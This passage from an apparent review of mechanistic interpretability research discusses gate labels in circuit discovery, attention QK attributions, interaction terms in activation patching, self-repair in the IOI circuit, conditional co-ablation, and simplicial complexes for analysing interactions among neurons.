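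A greedy search does slightly better but mislabels the edges it finds. Suppose ACDC tests the edges from A, B and C in that order. With noising, it drops A because B and C are enough to keep the component on, then keeps B and C because neither is enough alone. With denoising, restoring A does nothing, so the search treats A as unimportant and leaves it restored. Restoring either B or C then switches the component on, so the search keeps both. B and C therefore appear in both circuits and get the label ADDER, and A is left out.

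The procedure fails in a similar way on exclusive or, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can't capture this logic. Changing one input always changes the output, so both searches keep both edges. The procedure then labels the edges ADDER, the label for inputs that do not interact.

Labels on single edges also don't record which edges act as a group. Suppose four OR edges lead into one component. The component might compute a four-way OR, or it might add up two separate two-way ORs. In both cases, noising any one edge has no effect and denoising any one edge has an effect. But ablating both inputs to one of the two-way ORs removes half the output, while ablating the same two edges has no effect on a four-way OR. To show the difference, a graph would need an extra node or a hyperedge for each group.

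The labels also depend on the choice of prompts. If a researcher swaps the clean and corrupted prompts, noising becomes denoising, and every AND becomes an OR. Even a correct sign can have several explanations. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that heads with quite different roles in the IOI circuit had interactions of the same sign.

### Using the labels to edit a model

Gate labels matter most when someone wants to switch a behaviour off. Removing one input disables an AND gate, but disabling an OR gate requires removing all of its inputs. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this difference in *CLUE* for unlearning, which means making a model lose some knowledge while keeping its other abilities. They find one circuit for what the model should forget and another for what it should retain, and translate the gates of both into logical clauses. A program then searches for a way to label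 every component "keep" or "edit" so that the first circuit turns off and the second stays on.

Suppose the unwanted behaviour depends on A AND B, and the wanted behaviour depends on A. The program can keep A and edit B. If the unwanted behaviour depends on A OR B, both must be edited, which conflicts with keeping A for the wanted behaviour. The method then fine-tunes A for both forgetting and retention, but trains B only to forget. The researchers tested this on two models with about 7 billion parameters, using data on cyberattacks, biological hazards and harmful responses, and report better forgetting and retention than earlier localisation methods.

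ADDER gates don't fit this scheme, because a clause is either true or false. The researchers treat an ADDER as an OR in the circuit to be forgotten and as an AND in the circuit to be retained. Both choices are cautious, since they require removing every contribution to the unwanted behaviour and keeping every contribution to the wanted one. But they can create conflicts where a partial edit would have been enough, and the clauses no longer record how much each input contributes.

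Labels can also go out of date, so a labelled circuit from before fine-tuning is a poor guide to the model afterwards. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used gate-labelled circuits to count conflicts between tasks while fine-tuning Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. The circuits moved to other components during training, even for tasks that the models already did well. Attention components changed much more than MLP components.

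### Attention as a three-way link

Anthropic's attribution graphs didn't show why attention heads attend where they do, because the method froze the attention patterns. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) restores much of this information. It takes its labels from the model's arithmetic, so it doesn't have to infer a gate from ablations.

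Let $x_q$ be the residual stream at the position that reads, and $x_k$ the residual stream at a position it might read from. The head turns $x_q$ into a query and $x_k$ into a key, and multiplies the two to get an attention score. A single matrix $W_{QK}$ can stand for both transformations:

$$z_{qk} = x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k.$$

The researchers train sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features. If feature $i$ has direction $u_i$, activation $a_i$ at the reading position and activation $b_i$ at the other position, the score becomes

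$$z_{qk} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j \left(u_i^\top W_{QK}\, u_j\right) + \text{terms for biases and reconstruction errors}.$$

Each term in the double sum belongs to one query feature and one key feature, and is zero if either is inactive. The label is a list of these terms, which Kamath and colleagues call QK attributions, sorted by size.

The score then determines how much information flows. A function called softmax turns the scores for all positions into shares of attention that add up to 1:

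$$A_{qk} = \frac{e^{z_{qk}}}{\sum_{k'} e^{z_{qk'}}}.$$

What the head moves travels along a separate route, the value path. For a source feature $s$ at position $k$ and a target feature $t$ at position $q$ in the next layer, the head's contribution to the edge is

$$b_s\, c_t \left(u_t^\top W_{OV}\, u_s\right) A_{qk},$$

where $c_t$ is the target's activation and $W_{OV}$ describes what the head copies from one position to the other. The share of attention multiplies the value. An effect on the target can therefore depend jointly on three features: a query feature, a key feature and a value feature.

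A small example shows that the query, key and value features have a three-way interaction. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions. The score for the second position is always 0. The score for the first is 4 if the query feature and the key feature are both active, and 0 otherwise. The first position gets 98% of the attention when both are active and 50% when either is missing. Suppose a value feature at the first position sends 10 units multiplied by that attention. Then 9.8 units arrive when the query and key features are both active, and 5 when either is missing. Without the value feature, nothing arrives. Applying the interaction formula to the damages from all possible ablations gives a three-way term of +4.8. An edge with frozen attention shows only the 9.8 units from the value feature.

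Experiments at Anthropic give some support for studying the parts together. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues compared features trained jointly on what to move and where to move it against features trained only on what to move. The jointly trained features were somewhat easier to interpret and gave a better reconstruction in most settings. The researchers concluded that what is moved and where it is moved are probably coupled, but they present the work as preliminary.

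### Is a banana yellow?

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" The model answered "Yes", and it answered "No" when "red" replaced "yellow". They found no clear evidence that the model recalled the colour of bananas and compared it with the stated colour.

They traced each answer backwards. "Yes" came from a feature for plausible properties of things, and "No" from a feature for discordant statements. Both received strong input from features on the word "banana". These inputs differed a little between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the different answers, and an ordinary graph would have provided no further explanation.

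The difference was in which heads carried the edges. Heads that the researchers named concordance heads carried the edge in the yellow case, and discordance heads carried it in the red case. The QK attributions showed that this happened because the heads' attention scores depended on the combination of colour and fruit. The pair "yellow" (query) and "banana" (key) raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while "red" and "banana" did the reverse.

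To test this, the researchers strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one only in the query input to these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished correct from incorrect sums when the model checked whether 18+5=23. In that check, a feature for numbers five apart interacted with the feature for "5".

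In the example about the year World War II ended, the method also shows how the model picked answer B, which the earlier graph did not. The heads responsible matched a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question with a key feature for "correct answer". But error nodes hid most of how the model worked out that 1945 was correct.

These labels are hard to apply to features several layers apart, because the number of chains of heads that can carry information between them grows exponentially with the number of layers. The researchers therefore placed features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. This meant giving up the transcoders that had made effects through MLP layers additive. The new graphs explain more about attention, but their MLP edges are more specific to the prompt.

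### From pairs to rules

In May 2026, *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues) released a tool for studying attention heads across many texts. Within Anthropic, the tool can compute QK attributions for any pair of tokens on request. In one poem, a head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The top pair of features in the attribution was one for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The value path then copied the line break, so the head was doing ordinary induction, but matching rhymes instead of repeated words.

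Sometimes the researchers could replace many pairs with one rule. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, although one was in a different country. In 98% of the sentences, one head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. A country's query vector pointed away from the keys of its own cities (an average cosine similarity of −0.47) and was unrelated to those of other cities (+0.01). This rule replaces a list of individual country–city pairs, but it accounted for only part of what the head did on ordinary text.

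Lists of pairs can also suggest the wrong rule. Another head linked the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". The attributions suggested that it did so for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested each year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

The lists also grow with the square of the number of features. The tool draws on a dictionary of 10 million features, which allows $10^{14}$ pairs for each head. Most features are inactive on a given prompt, but 100 active features at each of two positions still make 10,000 pairs. Jermyn and colleagues are trying to avoid this by learning query and key features in matched pairs, so that each query feature interacts only with its matching key feature. The lists would then grow in proportion to the number of features.

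Even a complete list of pairs explains only an attention score, not the resulting attention, because softmax makes the attention to each position depend on the scores of all positions. A head could use B as a backup for A, reading B only when A is absent, just by giving A a higher score. Luger and colleagues point out that they would miss such a rule because they studied one pair of positions at a time.

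Heads can also substitute for one another. In one example, the model completed a sentence with "Sally" by attending to an earlier "Aunt Sally". To stop it, Kamath and colleagues had to alter the key inputs of roughly 3–10% of all heads. They suspect that other heads began to attend when the altered ones stopped. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. The QK attributions for any one of these heads explain its own score, but they do not show that another head will take over if that head stops attending.

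## The view that interactions should be measured alongside the graph

Another response is to keep the circuit graph as it is and report measured interactions alongside it. Readers still get one score per component, and they also learn where those scores are misleading. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warned that counterfactual experiments work poorly when several causes are each sufficient for the same effect. In June 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out how much of an ordinary patching score consists of interaction. A month later, Gong, Lu and colleagues, in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, introduced a test for components that start to matter only after others are removed.

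### What a noising score contains

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare four runs of a network, one for each combination of clean or corrupted values for one component and clean or corrupted values for everything else.

| | Component clean | Component corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Rest clean | $Y_{11}$ | $Y_{10}$ |
| Rest corrupted | $Y_{01}$ | $Y_{00}$ |

The noising score is the difference across the top row, $Y_{11} - Y_{10}$, and most researchers use it as their measure of importance. The denoising score is the difference across the bottom row, $Y_{01} - Y_{00}$. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call it the pure indirect effect. It is "pure" because the rest of the network starts from corrupted values, so any improvement must come through the component. The difference between the two scores is the interaction term INT:

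$$\underbrace{Y_{11} - Y_{10}}_{\text{noising}} = \underbrace{Y_{01} - Y_{00}}_{\text{pure effect}} + \underbrace{\left(Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}\right)}_{\text{INT}}.$$

INT is usually negative when other parts can do some of the component's work, as in an OR, and positive when the component depends on them, as in an AND.

The equation is only arithmetic and holds for any system. The claim about transformers is that INT will seldom be exactly zero, because of the residual stream. A head adds its output to the running total, while the rest of the total goes past the head unchanged. This remainder, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the bypass, contains the outputs of all earlier layers and of the other heads in the same layer. Later layers receive only the sum. If they respond to it nonlinearly, the head's effect depends on what the bypass contains.

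### Interaction as curvature

Let $\Psi(z)$ be the output as a function of the residual stream $z$ at the point where the component writes to it. Going from the corrupted prompt to the clean one changes the component's output by $\delta_M$ and the bypass by $\delta_B$. If $z'$ is the corrupted value of the stream, the four runs put it at $z'$, $z' + \delta_M$, $z' + \delta_B$ and $z' + \delta_M + \delta_B$, which are the corners of a parallelogram. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

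$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad \bar{H} = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \nabla^2 \Psi(z' + s\,\delta_M + t\,\delta_B)\, ds\, dt.$$

The Hessian $\nabla^2\Psi$, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the effect of moving $z$ in one direction changes as $z$ moves in another. Its average over the parallelogram is $\bar{H}$. The proof writes the noising and denoising scores as integrals along $\delta_M$, then writes their difference as an integral along $\delta_B$.

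For example, suppose the output is the product of two numbers in the stream, both 0 in the corrupted run. The component increases the first to 2 and the bypass increases the second to 3. The output is 6 in the clean run and 0 in the other three runs, so the denoising score is 0, the noising score is 6, and INT is 6. If the output were the sum of the two numbers, both scores would be 2 and INT would be 0.

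INT is therefore zero if the component or the bypass doesn't change between the prompts, or if their effects add. Otherwise its size is at most the size of $\delta_M$ times the size of $\delta_B$ times the greatest curvature in the parallelogram. Researchers control the first two factors through their choice of prompts. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved six IOI heads gradually from their clean to their corrupted values, INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

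### How far the two scores disagree

They then ranked all the attention heads in several models by each score and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task | Change to the prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word, singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
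| "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" | Last two digits of the first year set to 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |

As the curvature formula predicts, the rankings agree best when the prompts are nearly the same. But the low correlations should be interpreted carefully, because they give every head equal weight. On IOI with unrelated names, the 100 heads ranked 29th to 128th by noising all score between +0.052 and −0.024, while the top head scores 1.214. The order of those 100 heads is close to arbitrary, so a correlation of 0.509 could arise without any important head changing rank. The scores of individual heads are better evidence that important heads do change rank.

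Tracr compiles short programs into transformers, which researchers use to evaluate circuit-finding methods because they know the correct answer. Interactions were mostly absent from these models. In 99 of the 129 compiled programs that Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined, INT was below $10^{-5}$ for every component and input pair. Tracr stores each program variable in its own directions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so the effects usually add. A method that does well on these programs could therefore still fail on a trained network.

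This additivity also depends on what counts as a component. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) compiled programs that detect an A followed by a B. One compiled variable records whether the pattern has occurred, and a model that adds up separate contributions predicts the result perfectly if it includes that variable. If the model instead includes only the previous and current tokens, it explains about half of the variance for the same program, and Erramilli had to add products of pairs to restore a perfect fit.

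### The IOI heads one by one

For the IOI circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 prompts, each paired with a second prompt containing three unrelated names. The figures below are changes in the logit difference.

| Head | Role | Pure effect (denoising) | INT | Noising score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
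| L10H10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 does more than any other head to restore the right answer in a corrupted run. Yet corrupting it in a clean run costs only 0.294, which puts it twelfth. L9H6 comes second by denoising and 142nd of 144 by noising, because the model does better on this metric when that head alone is corrupted. Four of the backup heads behave much like name movers, and they fall from between 4th and 12th place to between 15th and 128th. (The largest fall, of 116 places, belongs to L9H0, whose score changes by only 0.1.)

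Denoising alone would also miss part of the circuit. The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads work together to detect that a name occurs twice, and the corrupted prompts contain no repeated name, so restoring just one of these heads has almost no effect. All nine of these heads are among the top 26 by noising, but only L5H5 is among the top 26 by denoising. Each score misses a different part of a circuit that Wang and colleagues had established by other means, which is the best argument in the work for reporting both.

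Choosing prompts that make INT small would also be a mistake. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names instead of replacing them with unrelated ones, the scores nearly agreed, but noising left all four induction heads out of the top 26. With unrelated names, it had ranked one of them, L5H5, second. The swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, so the experiment barely tests the heads that detect repetition. Averages also hide variation between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompts exceeded the size of its mean.

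### Pairs and larger sets

INT measures each head's interaction with everything around it. To see which heads are responsible, Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured interactions between pairs of heads. For pairs, a positive value means that the joint damage is greater than the sum of the separate damages, which is the reverse of the sign convention for INT. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the nine heads that detect repetition had negative interactions, down to −0.503. This is the AND-like pattern of a chain, where breaking a second link adds less damage than breaking that link alone would cause.

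The S-inhibition heads had positive interactions with both negative name movers, although neither kind backs up the other. L10H7, a negative name mover, normally lowers the logit difference, so ablating it raises the difference by 1.25. When L8H6, an S-inhibition head, is already ablated, ablating L10H7 raises it by only 0.62. Ablating both heads is therefore worse than their separate scores imply, because about half of the benefit of ablating L10H7 depends on L8H6. A positive interaction can mean either redundancy or conditional harm, and telling which requires looking at the individual scores.

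The same measurement revealed unexpected positive interactions among the first few MLP layers of the circuit for the "war lasted from 1517 to 15" task. Earlier researchers had described these layers largely as a chain, which should produce negative interactions. Layer 0 did have negative interactions with layers 1, 2 and 3. But ablating layer 1 lowered the metric by 0.374, ablating layer 2 lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107, an interaction of +0.216. Layer 2 also had a positive interaction with layer 3, so it seems to do some of the same work as both layers 1 and 3.

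For any set $C$, the damage from noising all its members at once splits into three sums:

$$v(C) = \sum_{M \in C} \mathrm{PIE}(M) + \sum_{M \in C} \mathrm{INT}(M) + \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq C \\ |T| \geq 2}} I(T),$$

where PIE is the pure indirect effect and $I(T)$ is the interaction among the members of $T$. Scoring heads one at a time, in either direction, gives no information about the third sum. That sum matters for faithfulness, since testing a circuit means noising every component outside it at once.

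In the IOI circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that this third kind of term can make ablating the whole model do less damage than ablating part of it. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit account for the gap. With the circuit intact, ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44, which is the only one of these effects that a faithfulness test measures. Once the circuit has been ablated, ablating them raises the logit difference by 1.08, because they are then pushing the output toward the wrong name. The interaction between the two groups is therefore −2.52. Ablating everything did less damage than ablating the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so the effect isn't due to a few odd prompts.

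### Self-repair and conditional co-ablation

The backup heads are an example of self-repair, in which the rest of a network makes up for some of the effect of a lost component. Self-repair also occurs outside IOI. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated the heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training text and found that the model compensated, imperfectly, for the loss of many heads in the later layers.

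Gong and colleagues start from a circuit that somebody has already found. The researcher supplies a primary set $S$, such as the three name movers, and asks which other heads become more important once $S$ is gone. The method, conditional co-ablation or CoAx, tests each candidate head $u$ twice. It measures how far ablating $u$ shifts the logits of the intact model, then how far ablating $u$ shifts the logits of the model without $S$:

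$$\delta_u = z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}.$$

Here $z_M$ is the list of logits for all possible next tokens after ablating the set $M$. The size of a shift $\delta$ is its variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability $p_i$ in the intact model:

$$E(\delta) = \sum_i p_i\,(\delta_i - \bar{\delta})^2, \qquad \bar{\delta} = \sum_i p_i\, \delta_i.$$

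Gong and colleagues average this over prompts. Subtracting $\bar\delta$ removes any change that is the same for all tokens, since such a change doesn't affect the model's probabilities. The score is the growth $E(\delta_{u|S}) - E(\delta_u)$. Computing it doesn't require knowing the correct answers to the prompts.

Gong and colleagues give a simple proof that testing heads in the intact model may not be enough. In their example, the primary set $S$ contributes $w$ to the logits, and a backup head $b$ contributes $w$ only when $S$ is missing. Another head, $n$, is active but nothing uses its output. In the intact model, $b$ and $n$ can have the same activation, and both have zero gradient and no effect when ablated. Any score calculated from these three facts must therefore be the same for $b$ and $n$. When $S$ is missing, ablating $b$ removes $w$ from the logits, while ablating $n$ still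 has no effect.

The second result concerns interaction orders. Take a primary set of two heads, A and B. By the formula for interactions, the damage from ablating A, B and $u$ is the sum of the interactions of all their subsets. The damage from ablating only A and B contains all the same terms except those that include $u$. Subtracting leaves

$$v(ABu) - v(AB) = I(u) + I(Au) + I(Bu) + I(ABu).$$

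$I(u)$ is the damage from ablating $u$ alone, so subtracting it as well leaves the interactions of every order between $u$ and the primary set. The same holds for larger primary sets and for each entry in the list of logits. In a three-way OR, all pair interactions are zero, but removing A and B and then testing $u$ reveals the whole effect.

The number of forward passes grows only linearly with the number of candidates. On IOI, testing 141 candidates took 283 forward passes per prompt, in addition to the clean one. Testing every candidate with each name mover separately took 567 and covered only pairwise interactions.

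However, the result is a total, and terms within it can cancel. The score also compares the sizes of effects and ignores their signs. If a head's effect reversed from −1 to +1, its growth would be zero despite an interaction of +2.

### How well the method finds backups

Gong and colleagues supplied the three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small. They scored the rankings by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so guessing gives 0.5. CoAx reached 0.941. A corrected form of attribution patching reached 0.665, the best result among standard attribution methods that use only the intact model. Testing heads only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, so most of CoAx's improvement comes from subtracting the importance each head had before the removal.

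These figures look less one-sided beside some of the others in the same work:

- Ranking heads by how closely their activity in the intact model tracks that of the name movers gave 0.93, with no ablation at all. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only scores that consider each head by itself.
- The version limited to pairs gave 0.927, so the higher orders contributed little to finding these heads.
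- Only four of the eight backups were among the top eight heads.

The comparison omits denoising. Based on the ranks that Vaidyanathan and colleagues published for the eight backups, denoising would have an AUC of about 0.86 on the same 141 heads, and it doesn't need to be given a primary set. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the denoising figure relies on different prompts and on knowing the correct name, but it suggests that 0.665 is easy to beat.

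The controls are stronger evidence that the ranking is specific to the name movers. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the logit shift. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary set, the AUC averaged 0.40. They also checked whether normalisation could explain the result, since removing heads shrinks the residual stream and so scales up what remains. Holding the scale fixed raised the AUC to 0.983. Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers, which is close to what CoAx does, so Gong and colleagues built a second list of five dormant heads using only the intact model. CoAx scored 0.983 on that list.

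They next tested whether the selected heads carry out the repair. After removing the name movers, they froze the top eight heads at their original outputs so that they couldn't respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. Freezing eight heads chosen for similar activity caused a larger fall of 1.97, so the test confirms that the selected heads matter but doesn't show that they are the best choice.

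To test completeness, Gong and colleagues compared how much performance the circuit and the full model each lose when the name movers are removed. This test is much narrower than the one Wang and colleagues set, because it uses one knockout where they asked about every subset. The gap was 0.47 for the circuit without backups, 0.24 with the top eight heads added, 0.30 with the documented backups, and 0.50 with random heads. The lowest gap, 0.18, came from adding heads chosen only for their importance after the removal, few of which were documented backups. Gong and colleagues argue that closing the gap isn't the same as finding the right heads, and they also compare knockouts. Removing the name movers and the CoAx heads together gave a logit difference that was, on average, 0.99 away from the result of removing the name movers and the documented backups. They describe this as a close match,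 but the result with random heads was only 1.24 away.

Evidence from other settings is positive but weaker. Across 12 combinations of primary set and prompt form in GPT-2 small, growth correlated with directly measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Gong and colleagues also tested eight other models with up to 8 billion parameters, using each model's four strongest induction heads as the primary set. In all eight, removing ten more heads chosen by CoAx did more damage than removing ten random ones. But the corrected attribution patching that had scored 0.665 on IOI did about as well as CoAx, causing an average of 6.9 times the random level of damage, compared with 6.7 for CoAx.

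### Do the backups interact with the name movers?

The two works seem to disagree about the heads that made self-repair well known. Gong and colleagues found that the three name movers and eight backups form a strongly non-additive block. Ablating the eleven heads one at a time reduces performance by a total of 0.67, while ablating them together reduces it by 1.30. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, however, report that three of the backups (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0) have almost no interaction with the name movers, with interactions of at most 0.02 in magnitude.

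Most of the conflict disappears once all eight backups are counted, because a block can be strongly non-additive even if several of its members contribute little to the interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each backup's interaction with the name movers as a group. It was +0.60 for L11H2, +0.26 for L10H2, +0.10 for L10H6, +0.07 for L11H9 and +0.03 or less for the other four. The total is +1.06, and about four-fifths of it comes from L11H2 and L10H2.

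The experiments also differed in what they substituted for the heads' outputs. Gong and colleagues used zeros, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues used values from a prompt with unrelated names. Erramilli's measurements help with this comparison because they cover the same eleven heads with two kinds of ablation.

| Source | Replacement value | Interaction of name movers and backups |
|---|---|---|
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | From a prompt with unrelated names | +1.06 (sum over single backups) |
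| Gong and colleagues | Zero | +0.72 |
| Erramilli | Average over prompts of the same form | +1.08 |
| Erramilli | Zero | +1.27 |

The figure for Gong and colleagues is the joint damage of 1.30 minus the damage from ablating each group separately, 0.28 for the name movers and 0.30 for the backups. The first row isn't strictly comparable with the others because it leaves out interactions that involve two or more backups. Still, all four figures are positive and of similar size. The two zero-ablation measurements differ from each other by more than Erramilli's two kinds of ablation do, so the choice of prompts may matter at least as much as the replacement value.

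The head-by-head figures show that not every backup head fits the usual description. L10H2 does fit it. Measured by ablation, it raises the logit difference by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 without the name movers. L11H2, which has the largest interaction, is already active in the intact model, where it lowers the logit difference by 0.36. Once the name movers are gone, it raises the logit difference by 0.24. The three heads with almost no interaction are among the four that most resemble name movers in how they attend and copy. They do the same job with or without the name movers, so they are better described as additional name movers than as backups.

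The backups also account for only part of the repair, because the two negative name movers have less to suppress once the name movers are gone. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, attributed 39% of the self-repair to these two heads. In Erramilli's experiments, the interaction between the negative name movers and the name movers was +1.83, well above the +1.08 for the backups with the same kind of ablation.

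### Knowing where to look

CoAx needs a primary set, and Gong and colleagues leave the problem of finding one to others. The set need not be complete, since one name mover was enough for an AUC of 0.94, but including wrong heads does more harm than missing some. Adding four heads from outside the circuit to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74, and using the four induction heads instead lowered it to 0.36. A researcher studying an unfamiliar behaviour in a large model would have no documented circuit to start from and no list of backups to check the result against.

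Vaidyanathan and colleagues hope that INT can guide the search, because it needs only two patched runs per head. It would have failed for L11H2, which has an INT of +0.002 even though its interaction with the name movers is the largest of all the backups. INT is a total, and for this head its terms evidently cancel, so a small INT doesn't show that a head's effect is independent of the others. A single total also doesn't show whether redundancy and synergy are both present and partly cancel. Methods that split information into unique, redundant and synergistic parts address that problem. Vaidyanathan and colleagues accept that only an exhaustive search over sets is guaranteed to account for all interactions. *Slaying the Hydra*, an October 2026 work that cites theirs, deals with finding circuits while taking interactions into account.

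Erramilli proposes fitting a model in which the effects of ablations add, then reporting interactions only if including them improves predictions for combinations of ablations not used in the fit. For the IOI heads, the additive model's average error was 0.386. Adding a term for the interaction between name movers and backups reduced it only to 0.377, while a term for the interaction between name movers and negative name movers reduced it to 0.259. The backup interaction is large when both groups are completely ablated, but few of the tested combinations came close to that.

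Erramilli also applied the rule to refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B by pushing its activations along eight directions that distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. The additive model explained 98.3% of the variance on new combinations, and adding all 28 pair terms gave no detectable improvement. Interactions were therefore not needed to predict this set of interventions, but the heads behind a refusal may still interact, because the experiment pushed activations along chosen directions and did not ablate heads.

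## The view that higher-order structures should replace the graph

Gate labels and interaction measurements add joint effects to a description that still starts from single components. A more radical proposal treats links among several components as basic, with the ordinary arrow between two components as the smallest case. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) does this for small neural networks using directed simplicial complexes, because networks often spread one feature over several neurons, and a single "polysemantic" neuron can take part in several features. Suppressing several neurons in such a group together may change the rest of the group in ways that separate perturbations don't show.

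### Simplices, faces and filtrations

A directed simplex is an ordered list of different neurons. Its dimension is one less than its length, so an arrow from A to B is the one-dimensional simplex (A, B). Bleher treats the last neuron as the target and the others as sources. The simplex (A, B, C) means that suppressing A and B together changes C.

The faces of a simplex are the shorter sequences formed by deleting some of its entries and keeping the rest in order. The faces of (A, B, C) are the three single neurons and the edges (A, B), (A, C) and (B, C). A directed simplicial complex must contain every face of every simplex in it, whereas a hypergraph can contain a three-way link without any of the smaller links within it.

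A filtration assigns each simplex a number that can't be lower than the number of any of its faces. Here the number lies between 0 and 1 and reflects how much of the sources' activity must be removed before the target responds. The most immediate dependences have low numbers.

### Suppressing neurons by moving the input

Setting activations to zero can put a network into a state that no input would produce, and its response may reveal little about how it normally works. Bleher therefore changes the input so that the chosen neurons become inactive, and lets the unchanged network compute everything else.

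Suppose $m$ of the chosen neurons are still active, and let $J$ be the matrix of rates at which their activations change with each input coordinate. The input moves with a velocity $v$ that satisfies

$$J v = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\,(1, \dots, 1)^\top,$$

so all the active neurons decline at the same rate. If several velocities do this, the method takes the smallest, and if none does, it takes the smallest of those that come closest. The fraction of the sources' original total activity that has gone is $s$, which runs from 0 to 1.

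A statistical test then checks whether the typical change in the target's activation, across 128 inputs of the same kind, exceeds a small margin, usually 1% of the target's normal standard deviation. If the target passes at $s = 1$, the method also looks for the point on the path from which the change stays significant. The simplex's filtration value is that point or the highest value among its faces, whichever is larger.

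The method builds the complex one dimension at a time, first testing every ordered pair of neurons, then testing whether a third neuron can extend each admitted edge, and so on. It tests a larger simplex only if all its faces are already present.

### What the face requirement excludes

Bleher motivates this restriction by counting possible links. A general hypergraph allows links from any group of neurons to any other, so each of the $N$ neurons can be a source, a target or neither in a given link, which gives about $3^N$ possible links. There are only about $N^{k+1}$ simplices with at most $k$ sources.

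Most of that saving comes from limiting the number of sources and allowing only one target. A hypergraph with the same limits would have fewer candidates, because it wouldn't count different orderings of the sources separately. With eight neurons, there are 280 ways to choose four sources and a target, but 6,720 ordered lists of five neurons. The face requirement also saves work, by stopping the search early. When Bleher examined how the settings affect two handcrafted networks, no dimension needed more than 104 tests.

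Because of this requirement, the search can't find a joint effect that doesn't appear in smaller groups. For example, it misses a three-way OR whose input neurons can be silenced separately. Suppressing any one of them has no effect, so the complex has no edges into the OR and the method never suppresses all three together. The requirement also excludes some joint effects whose sources do have individual effects, because (A, B, C) needs an edge from A to B as well as edges from both to C.

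Redundancy causes the opposite problem. Suppose A and B are copies of the same value, and C is the OR of the two. Any change of input that turns off one copy also turns off the other, so each gets an ordinary edge to C, just as it would if C were their sum. The complex therefore doesn't show the redundancy, which ablation would reveal.

### Four quadrants

Bleher tested the method on networks that classify points in a plane by quadrant. In the first handcrafted network, four neurons detect the signs of the coordinates: $X_+$ is active when $x > 0$, $X_-$ when $x < 0$, and $Y_+$ and $Y_-$ do the same for $y$. Four more neurons, one per quadrant, combine them. For the upper right quadrant the formula is

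$$Q_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(X_+ + Y_+ - 1.25\,X_- - 1.25\,Y_-).$$

The other quadrants follow anticlockwise. Each quadrant's inputs gave a complex with ten edges and four two-dimensional simplices, and the four complexes were identical after relabelling. The edges for the first quadrant were:

| Edges | Filtration value | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| $X_+ \to Q_1$, $Y_+ \to Q_1$ | Below 0.01 | Forward |
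| $Q_1 \to X_+$, $Q_1 \to Y_+$ | Below 0.01 | Backward |
| $X_+ \to Q_2$, $Y_+ \to Q_4$ | 0.17 for the first | Forward |
| $Q_1 \to Q_2$, $Q_1 \to Q_4$ | 0.84 for the first | Within a layer |
| $Q_1 \to X_-$, $Q_1 \to Y_-$ | 0.98 and 0.97 | Backward |

The earliest edges match the design. The later ones describe how the moving input approaches and enters neighbouring quadrants.

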